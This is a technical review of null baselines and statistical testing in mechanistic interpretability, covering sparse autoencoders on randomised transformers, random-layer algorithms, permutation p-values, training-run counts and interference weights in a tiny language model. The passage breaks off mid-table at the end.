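An SAE has too many features to read by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability scores. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short explanation of the feature. A language model then sees passages with some tokens marked and, using only the explanation, judges whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE.

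They compared five versions of each model. The two Gaussian versions are the matched-weight null described earlier.

| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Everything |
| Gaussian, embeddings kept | Noise with each matrix's mean and variance | Trained | Weight sizes and learned token vectors |
| Gaussian, embeddings replaced | Noise with each matrix's mean and variance | Noise, but fixed for each token | Weight sizes and token identity |
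| Step 0 | Original starting weights | Original starting values | Starting scale and token identity |
| Control | Trained | New noise every time a token appears | Learned layers, but no token identity |

Token identity means a word always enters the network as the same vector. All three randomised models keep it, including the two without trained embeddings, and only the control destroys it.

In every size of model, the randomised versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control.

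| Model | Interpretability scores across layers | Further check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | Fell in later layers | Five random seeds |
| Pythia-160m | Fell in later layers | Similar pattern with feature lists 16 to 128 times the vector's length |
| Pythia-410m | Fell in later layers | Similar pattern with ten times as much training text for the SAE |
| Pythia-1b | No overall fall | A tiny SAE that rebuilt activations worse still scored about the same |
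| Pythia-6.9b | Trained model's scores fell in later layers | Scores compared with how many different tokens activate each feature |

Scores rose with model size in all versions except the control. Standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models. Only the smallest model has repeated seeds, so small gaps between versions of the larger models are weak evidence of real differences.

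### Where trained and random networks differed

The features themselves were quite different. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally low and did not rise in the same way.

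A feature from layer 28 of a randomised Pythia-6.9b responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Another, from layer 20, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model used to explain the features described this one as nouns for people or entities with authority, so it can miss even a simple pattern.

In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9b, features that responded to fewer distinct tokens tended to score better. Unlike them, the trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and still scored well. An average score hides this difference because "fires on the token *small*" counts as much as an abstract concept.

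### Why random networks score well

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zero feature strengths and *D* holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active.

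Even random embeddings give an untrained network some structure, because they make tokens easy to tell apart. Among 50,000 random token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a given token's closest neighbour would have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.07. The residual stream then carries these distinct vectors forward.

The other hypothesis is that random layers create sparse structure of their own. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and, separately, Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation through a random two-layer MLP. Before the MLP, an SAE could reconstruct the artificial data with far fewer active features than the noise, at the same accuracy. After the MLP, the gap was much smaller, which suggests that the MLP's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random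 MLP.

They leave open which effect dominates in full transformers. The control's low scores favour the first hypothesis as an explanation for the interpretability scores, because even trained layers did not produce explainable features without token identity. But the control has no random layers, so it doesn't test the second hypothesis directly.

### From the first version to the published one

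The first version, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), suggested that SAEs might provide only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version that Heap and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 refers to automated metrics in its title instead. It states that a high average score does not establish that SAEs have found meaningful features in a trained model, but that the results do not show that SAEs fail to find them. The evidence supports this narrower claim better, because the entropy measurements show that similar averages can come from very different features.

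Heap and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods against strong null models, such as random transformers, and developing measures of whether a feature matters to the model's computation. They offer token entropy as a first attempt at a better measure, though it is a rough guide to abstractness. The control also had high entropy, although its features were mostly unexplainable.

Several replies to the first version made a similar point about evaluation. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion, commenters argued that single-token features inflate the scores because they are the easiest to explain. One recalled that Anthropic researchers had tried SAEs on a one-layer model with shuffled weights in 2023. When the researchers read the features by hand, they also found many single-token ones but could make little sense of the others, a difference from trained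 models that did not show up in the later automated averages.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A random transformer tests whether the features come from training the model. A different null keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE, to test whether the SAE needs to be trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma-2-2B. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

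In the main results, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

The soft-frozen SAE accounts for the closest matches, but it is much less random than its name suggests because it has plenty of room to learn useful directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

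Fully freezing either the decoder or the encoder reduced performance more than soft-freezing did. In one type of SAE, the share of activation variance reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.79 with soft-freezing, 0.60 with a frozen encoder and 0.58 with a frozen decoder. Editing scores in another type fell from about 0.73 to roughly 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

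Freezing the encoder or decoder did less to reduce accuracy at predicting a concept from one feature. At one setting, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, so some will do well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

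SAEs have since clearly beaten a random baseline in at least one use. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, giving rare features extra weight in both. The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, its mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right match always comes first) was 0.10 to 0.55 higher.

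Other measures can move in unexpected directions when part of the SAE is random. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts features whose activity affects the model's output. The trained SAE had 328, and replacing its decoder with a random one reduced this to 225. Replacing the encoder instead raised the count to 3,040 because a random encoder switches on nearly every feature, so a larger count is not evidence of better features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, in some experiments with limited compute, SAEs from different seeds had decoder directions barely more alike than random ones, even though their reconstruction appeared to have converged.

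### What random layers can compute

Random transformers can also carry out algorithms, a more substantial kind of structure than explainable features. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention and MLP layer at its random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a prediction.

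The experiments tested two-layer models on four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the "needle in a haystack" task, it reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then gives the value for one marker. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts, with the model's width in each heading. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step.

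| Task | Random layers, 1,024 | Random layers, 16 | Fully trained, 1,024 | Fully trained, 16 | Fully trained LSTM, 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

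Width matters because the embeddings have to select a part of the random network that already does something useful, which Zhong and Andreas call subspace selection. In the wide random models, ten directions accounted for between 21% and 81% of the variance in the final layer's activity, depending on the task. If the variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 directions, ten would account for about 1%.

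The solutions also looked like those in trained networks. On the needle task, one random head attended from each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer attended from the final marker to the right value, much like an induction circuit. On modular addition, the trained embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models.

Models with random layers did much worse than fully trained ones on tasks that need a lot of storage. When Zhong and Andreas tested models on memorising arbitrary pairings, the fully trained model got 80.5% right and the random one got 4.5%. The fully trained model stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, and the random one stored 0.41. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. Larger fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical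 but made little sense.

Depth is another limit on random transformers. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that a random transformer's accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. With more random layers, the vectors for different tokens become more alike and harder to tell apart.

These experiments show a weakness in tests that use only weights. The random layers are drawn from the initialisation distribution, so the connections between them should look ordinary against a null of fresh random weights, even though the layers take part in a working addition algorithm. Zhong and Andreas similarly conclude that inspecting parameter matrices without the data may reveal only a limited part of what a model has learned.

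### Induction heads with frozen queries and keys

Dong and colleagues froze a smaller part of the network. Their "Frozen-QK" transformer keeps its query and key weights at their random starting values but trains its value weights, MLPs and embeddings. They also built "MixiT", in which the attention pattern is random and fixed, so each head attends to the same positions whatever the text. Their retrieval task is a version of the needle task, and their *k*-hop task requires the model to repeat an induction step several times.

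| Model | Retrieval accuracy | *k*-hop accuracy | Log perplexity, Wikipedia text | Log perplexity, educational web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Lower perplexity means better predictions of the next token. Frozen-QK's perplexity is about 34% higher than the full model's on Wikipedia text and 12% higher on the web text, though the gap looks smaller in logarithms. Its retrieval accuracy also falls faster than the full model's as the list gets longer. But it clearly learns induction, since Dong and colleagues show a first-layer head attending to the previous token and a second-layer head using the result to find the right value. MixiT's failure suggests that the attention pattern has to depend on the input, even if the query and key weights don't need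 to be trained.

An attention score depends on two token vectors as well as the weights. If *h* is the vector at the current position and *g* the vector at an earlier one, the score is *h*ᵀ(*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K)*g*, leaving out scaling and position. Freezing *W*_Q and *W*_K fixes the matrix *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K but not *h* and *g*. Training can change the embeddings and the previous-token head's output until the fixed matrix gives matching tokens a high score. If there are several heads, the network can also use whichever random head comes closest to the required pattern.

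So the presence of an induction head shows that training arranged the network to make that head's query and key weights perform induction, but it does not show that training shaped those weights.

Structural measurements such as composition scores and eigenvalue tests can support the claim that two heads work together, but they don't show which head changed during training. A composition score could rise above chance because only the writing head learned. The eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used has the same limitation, because the matrix they examined for token matching also includes the embeddings and the previous-token head's output.

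Frozen-QK shows that induction can develop without changes to the query and key weights, but not that those weights stay random in ordinary training. To test a particular model, a researcher could restore an induction head's initial query and key weights in the finished network. If induction survives, the changes to those weights were unnecessary for it. If it fails, the finished network relies on those changes, although another training run might have produced induction without them.

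### Separating data, architecture and learning

A pattern inside a network can come from regularities in the data, from how the architecture processes any input, or from training, and each source needs a different comparison. The single-token features in random transformers come largely from the data. Adebayo and colleagues found that even one random convolutional layer can produce edge-like saliency maps, so those maps come partly from the architecture.

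| Possible source | Comparison | What a difference indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The same network on real inputs and on noise | The pattern depends on regularities in the inputs |
| Architecture | An untrained network and its raw inputs, or two untrained architectures | The architecture adds the pattern without learning |
| Training on anything | A network trained on scrambled data and an untrained one | Fitting even meaningless data produces the pattern |
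| Learning the real task | Networks trained on real and scrambled data | The pattern depends on the regularities of the task |
| Learning in particular weights | A fully trained network and one trained with those weights frozen | The pattern benefits from changing those weights |

Heap and colleagues used a version of the first comparison as their control. The usual comparison of a trained network with an untrained one combines the third and fourth comparisons, so it can't distinguish the effects of learning the task from the general effects of training.

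The sources of a pattern can depend on one another, so these comparisons don't divide it into shares that add up to 100%. In Zhong and Andreas's modular addition experiment, the layers between the input embeddings and the unembedding were random, and guessing would give 0.5% accuracy on new sums. Training only the unembedding gave 0.4% and training only the input embeddings gave 1.2%, but training both gave 100%.

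## How many random draws and training runs are enough?

For a single test, 999 draws from the null model are usually enough. The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. One run can show that a pattern is possible, five can show that it appears in most runs, and it takes about 60 to show that it appears in nearly all.

Null draws take little compute because shuffling a network requires no training. But they show only how unusual that one network is, and a thousand shuffles of one model still cover only one training run.

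Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used many null draws but few training runs. They trained a model on simulated cells to predict how changing one gene's activity affects other genes. They then scored how much the model relied on each gene and checked whether high scores matched the regulatory connections built into the simulation. They also compared the scores with 999 degree-preserving rewirings of the gene network. One type of score matched the true network better than it matched any of the rewired ones. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the match in this model, but they studied only one model of this kind, so a second training run might give a different result.

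### The smallest possible p-value

If *b* of *m* null draws are at least as extreme as the real network, the empirical p-value is

p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*)

The added ones count the real network as a draw. If the null model had generated it, its value would be equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1 values, so it would rank first with probability 1/(*m* + 1). This is the lowest possible p-value, which is 0.05 with 19 draws and 0.001 with 999. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' result has a p-value of exactly 0.001, so we know only that the true value is probably not much higher.

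Some software calculates *b*/*m* instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) estimates that most published p-values from permutation tests are too low by about 1/*m*. This error hardly matters for one test with many draws, but a p-value of zero stays significant after correction for any number of tests.

Results close to a threshold need more draws. If the true p-value is 0.05, a test with 99 draws will usually give an estimate between 0.02 and 0.10, and one with 999 draws will usually give an estimate between 0.04 and 0.06.

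The formula also assumes that the draws are a fair sample of what the null model allows. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no two draws are equivalent. Small graphs can break this condition. The five-node graph in the section on feedforward loops has only 13 versions with the same degrees, including the original, which has the most loops. Its true p-value is therefore 1/13, or 0.08. If a researcher makes 999 draws with repeats allowed, about 77 will be the original graph, and the formula will give roughly the right answer. But if the code discards copies of the original, it will report 0.001.

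### Five draws and a z-score of 3

Many studies use only five or ten null draws and report a z-score. A z-score of 3 has a two-sided p-value of 0.003 if the null distribution is normal with a known mean and standard deviation, but a researcher with five draws has to estimate both from those draws.

The correction is to divide the z-score by √(1 + 1/*m*), which allows for error in the mean, and compare the result with a *t*-distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for error in the standard deviation. With *m* = 5 draws, a z-score of 3 becomes 3/√1.2 = 2.74, which has a p-value of about 0.05 with four degrees of freedom.

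| Null draws | Estimated standard deviation, as a share of the true one (95% range) | Two-sided p for a z-score of 3 | Lowest possible empirical p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 35–167% | 0.052 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 68–132% | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 86–114% | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 96–104% | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The second column shows why z-scores from five draws vary so much. If the true z-score is 3, the reported one could easily be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6, even if the estimated mean is exactly right.

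The last two columns differ because only the *t*-distribution assumes a bell curve.

### Skewed null distributions

More draws give a more accurate estimate of the null distribution's standard deviation, but they don't make that distribution normal. Many structural statistics can't go below zero and occasionally reach very high values by chance.

The composition score of two heads with one dominant channel each is an extreme example. When the heads are unrelated, the squared score has a standard deviation of about 141% of its mean, so a z-score of 3 means that the squared score is 5.2 times its mean. If the squared scores followed a bell curve, 0.14% of unrelated pairs would score at least this high by chance. In fact 2.2% do, about 16 times as many. A score of zero has a z-score of −0.7, so no pair could look unusually weak by its z-score.

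The empirical p-value is still correct in this case, as long as there are enough draws to reach the tail. A histogram of the null draws quickly shows whether a z-score is safe to use.

### How many training runs?

Suppose a researcher has three networks trained on real data and three controls trained on scrambled data. If the real data made no difference, any three of the six networks would be equally likely to have the three highest scores. There are 20 ways to choose three networks out of six, so even if all three real-data networks beat all three controls, the one-sided p-value is 1/20. With two of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so no result could be significant. With five of each, it is 1/252, or 0.004.

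This test checks whether two kinds of training differ on average. A researcher may instead want to know how often one kind of training produces a pattern. If a share *s* of all runs would show the pattern, *n* runs will all show it with probability *s*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest share still plausible after *n* successes in *n* runs.

| Runs, all showing the pattern | Lowest plausible share of all runs |
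| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

In several conditions, Filan and colleagues found that all five of their networks were more modular than every shuffled copy. Those results support the claim that most such networks are more modular than their shuffled copies, but five networks are too few to rule out that a third of such networks aren't.

Circuit interpretability studies have often relied on a single training run. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, notes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it would also appear in a model trained with a different random seed.

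In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading one training run can be. They examined 30 recurrent networks that could all tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to the correct answer for that input. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

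A researcher who trained only one network would most likely have found a three-unit circuit, but 11 of the 30 networks did not have one. A random sample of five of the 30 would have shown this variation about 92% of the time.

### Heads are not separate training runs

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small all come from one training run, so they don't count as 144 independent samples for claims about training in general. They come from the same random initialisation and data order, and each head's training depends on the others' outputs, so anything unusual in that run can affect all of them. Treating them as independent is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication.

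Even a weak correlation between the scores of heads in the same network can make a test unreliable. Suppose 5% of the variation in a score is between networks and the rest is between heads in the same network. The variance of a network's average over its 144 heads is then 1 + 143 × 0.05, or about 8, times as large as it would be if the heads were independent, so the 144 heads provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. A test that treats the heads as independent would find a "significant" difference between two groups of networks about half the time when there was none, instead of 5% of the time.

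The simplest solution is to reduce each network to one number, such as the average over its heads, and compare those numbers. With three trained networks and three controls, the lowest possible p-value is then 1/20, no matter how many heads each network has. Pairs of heads need even more care because each head belongs to many pairs. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small forms 132 pairs with later heads, so a single odd head can produce 132 odd scores.

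### What changes from one run to the next

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small models with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. To measure a head's stability, they used cosine similarity to compare its attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of each other copy. They took the highest similarity from each copy and averaged these values.

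Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in models with eight or more layers and in all the models without MLPs. It had little effect on how well the models predicted text.

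The figure of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a chance level. Attention weights are never negative, so any two heads will have some similarity. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another attends only to the previous token. Their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact. Part of the fall could instead come from a lower chance level on longer prompts.

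The dip in the middle layers may have a similar explanation. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer more than middle-layer heads do. A head in a layer of near-duplicates will have a good match in any other copy, whether or not training reliably produces that head. A useful baseline would be a head's similarity to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the other copy, with the same best-match search applied to both.

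Another of their results includes correlations computed from too few points. Within each model, they correlated each layer's stability with the size of its query weights. A two-layer model gives only two points, so its correlation has to be exactly 1 or −1. Seven of the eight two-layer models have a correlation of −1 and one has a correlation of 1. None of these means much alone, but the correlation is negative in 25 of all 26 models. That is reasonable evidence of a real relationship, because the sample is now the 26 models instead of the layers within one model.

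Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. Trott measured these heads at 16 points during training, on sentences from ten English stories. The heads consistently appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, but the layer they appeared in was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A study of one seed would therefore have got the timing right but could have been wrong about the layer.

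Trott also found that the training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The narrow range of steps in which the heads emerged is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated.

Larger models also reached higher peaks of previous-token attention. But Trott used the highest-scoring head in each model, and the smallest model has 24 heads while the largest has 384. Even if size had no effect on individual heads, the best of 384 would usually score higher than the best of 24.

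In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories that sometimes contained a secret code to recall later. The model learned to recall the code in all six runs, but used different heads each time. In one run, removing four first-layer heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. A list of head numbers from one run would be useless for the others, though partly because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

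Agreement between a few models can also be a coincidence. Xu reports that the share of heads doing identifiable specialised work stays at about 17–19% across an eightfold range of model sizes. A separate calculation counted the heads whose attention matched the induction pattern better than 99% of random controls. Their share was 18.1% and 18.5% in two Pythia models, but 25.8%, 4.7% and 27.3% in three larger models. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of similar type and size.

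### Rerunning the analysis is not retraining

The word "seed" can refer to a training run or to a random draw in the method for finding circuits, so a count of seeds can be ambiguous. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits are highly stable across 40 seeds, with an average overlap of 0.973. Those seeds controlled random choices in the method for finding circuits, not the training of the network. The result shows that the method gives repeatable answers, which is useful, but it does not show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

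The choice of prompts is another source of variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it in three fixed models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three standard tasks. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping) and extracted a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 with fresh sets of prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

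Fresh prompts changed the circuits less than resampled ones, which is odd because a new dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a resample does. Some of the instability may therefore come from the resampling itself. But individual edge scores also varied across prompts. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With a common approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

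The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. In one Llama model, changing how the method combined scores and replaced activations produced a circuit for the greater-than task whose Jaccard index with the median circuit was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A circuit that passes this test could still be unique to one training run.

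Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the same kind of resampling to choose more reliable edges. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges they considered in GPT-2 switched between helping and hurting the task, as did 6.5% in a Qwen model on a different task. They kept only edges whose confidence interval was clearly on one side of a threshold.

But their formula for this interval divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of resamples. That standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts, so with ten resamples the interval is about three times too narrow. With a thousand resamples of the same prompts, it would be about 32 times too narrow. This does little harm here, because the interval was only a filter and the resulting circuits were tested separately, but it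 would be a serious error in a claim about how certain an edge is.

A study with several training runs and a limited set of prompts should account for uncertainty from both. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that handles variation across training seeds and test examples together.

### Testing thousands of pairs

If a researcher tests all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small at the 0.05 level, about 475 will pass by chance even if no heads compose. With a one-sided threshold of z = 3, about 13 will still pass.

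The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/9,504, or about 0.000005, which corresponds to a one-sided z-score of about 4.4. An empirical p-value needs about 190,000 null draws per pair to get that low. With 999 draws, no pair could pass, however strongly its heads compose. The researcher can't safely rely on z-scores instead, because the normal approximation is least reliable far out in the tail.

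A better method is to use the maximum over all pairs:

1. Randomise every head in the network once, for example by giving each its own random rotation.
2. Score all 9,504 pairs in the randomised network and keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat this 999 times to get 999 maxima.
4. Compare each real pair with these maxima, using the usual formula for the empirical p-value.

A real pair is significant at the 0.05 level if fewer than 50 of the 999 maxima match or exceed its score. The comparison is fair because the highest real score and each random maximum are both the highest of 9,504 scores. It also requires far fewer draws than testing each pair separately, because it only has to estimate how often chance produces a score this high in any pair.

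The method also accounts for dependence between pairs that share a head. When scores tend to rise and fall together, there are effectively fewer separate chances for a false positive, so the maxima are lower and the threshold drops. Bonferroni ignores this dependence and can be too strict. Each draw has to randomise the whole network together, rather than each pair separately, to preserve the dependence.

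When chance variation differs between pairs, the researcher should put the scores on a common scale before taking the maximum, for example by converting each to a z-score using that pair's null mean and standard deviation. The real scores need the same conversion. Without a common scale, heads with a few dominant channels would supply most of the maxima and hide real connections between heads with more even channels.

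The maximum also corrects for skew. If all 9,504 pairs were independent and had one dominant channel in each head, the threshold for the squared score would be a z-score of about 14. A threshold of 4.4 would give dozens of false positives on average.

### Tests that nobody counts

A researcher who tries several statistics, thresholds or null models and reports the most striking result has run several tests, even if the paper mentions only one. Five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Analyses of the same network are usually correlated, so the actual chance is often lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the researcher tried.

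The threshold for what counts as a working circuit can determine whether circuit size appears to vary between training seeds. In a study of five language models that differ only in their seed, He and colleagues found that all five needed two attention heads at one threshold. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some needed two and others three. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report either finding.

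The maximum can cover some of these choices. If the researcher looked at Q-, K- and V-composition, each draw's maximum should be taken over all three, or 28,512 scores in total. If the code picks the best of several thresholds for the real network, it should do the same for each random one. The maximum does not correct for choosing among null models, because it describes the chance results under only one of them. A researcher who tried several null models can report the result under each.

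Another safeguard is to fix the analysis before looking at the data that will test it. Rezaei Jafari et al. developed their analysis on one of two simulated cell types and evaluated the other only after settling the procedure. He et al. registered 223 claims about circuits in language models, along with how many experiments each would take to confirm. They confirmed 220, and 89% fell within the predicted range.

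With extra training seeds, circuit researchers can use one network to choose the statistic, threshold and null model, then run the finished analysis once on the others. The first network doesn't count toward the sample, so a study that needs five independent runs has to train six networks.

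## If a pattern beats its baseline, what has been shown?

Beating a baseline shows that the baseline's randomising procedure rarely produces a pattern as strong as the one in the real network. The pattern may still be useless to the network, or even harmful, and the researcher's explanation of it may still be wrong.

### Rival explanations

Rejecting a null supports every explanation that predicts the same result, not just the researcher's own. Suppose a circuit has far more feedforward loops than random graphs with the same number of edges, and the researcher thinks training favoured the loops because they are useful. Suppose also that, before the test, this explanation had a 10% chance of being right, an explanation based on hubs had a 40% chance, and pure chance had the remaining 50%. If pure chance would produce the result one time in 1,000, and either of the other explanations would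 produce it nine times in ten, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of pure chance falls to about 0.1%. The researcher's explanation rises to about 20% and the hubs explanation to about 80%.

The test has nearly ruled out chance, but the researcher's explanation is still probably wrong. Hubs are still four times as likely, as they were before the test, and more draws from the same null won't change that ratio. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs a null that keeps the hubs, or an experiment for which they predict different results.

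Training favours whatever lowers the loss, but it also produces non-random structure as a side effect, so such structure in a trained network is not necessarily useful.

### A strong connection that only does harm

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured these side effects directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They used a transcoder, a small network that approximates the MLP's output, to describe the MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated the virtual weights that link the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs.

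The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters, and they all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Training therefore can't set each one separately, and strengthening a useful connection can create unwanted ones. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

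The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the model's prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because several paths contribute to each prediction and all of them give "E" a fairly high score, even though the attention path most favours "ely" and the MLP path most favours "ATION".

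Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. It is an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight *w* that feeds directly into one output token, it is

½ *w*² × the average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*)

where *s* is the activity of the source and *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Doubling the weight quadruples its effectiveness, but *p* can vary by a factor of millions. A very large weight therefore does almost nothing if the model never considers its target a plausible next token.

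Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. Unlike effectiveness, it depends on which token was correct. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has negative helpfulness, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

### Helpful and harmful weights come in all sizes

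Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur over the whole range of sizes. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights on pieces of Arabic script, where they are ineffective and harmful.

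Large weights can also cancel out. One feature responds strongly only to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second set of position weights, which reaches the feature through attention, almost exactly offsets the first. The weight from the line-break token is small. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens matter more, because they stop the feature from responding to those tokens. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would conclude that the feature tracks position.

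Effectiveness is a better guide than size, though not a perfect one. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Turner and colleagues also removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than if it assigned every token equal probability, and the last column compares each increase in loss with that improvement.

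| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Share of the model's improvement over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.2% |
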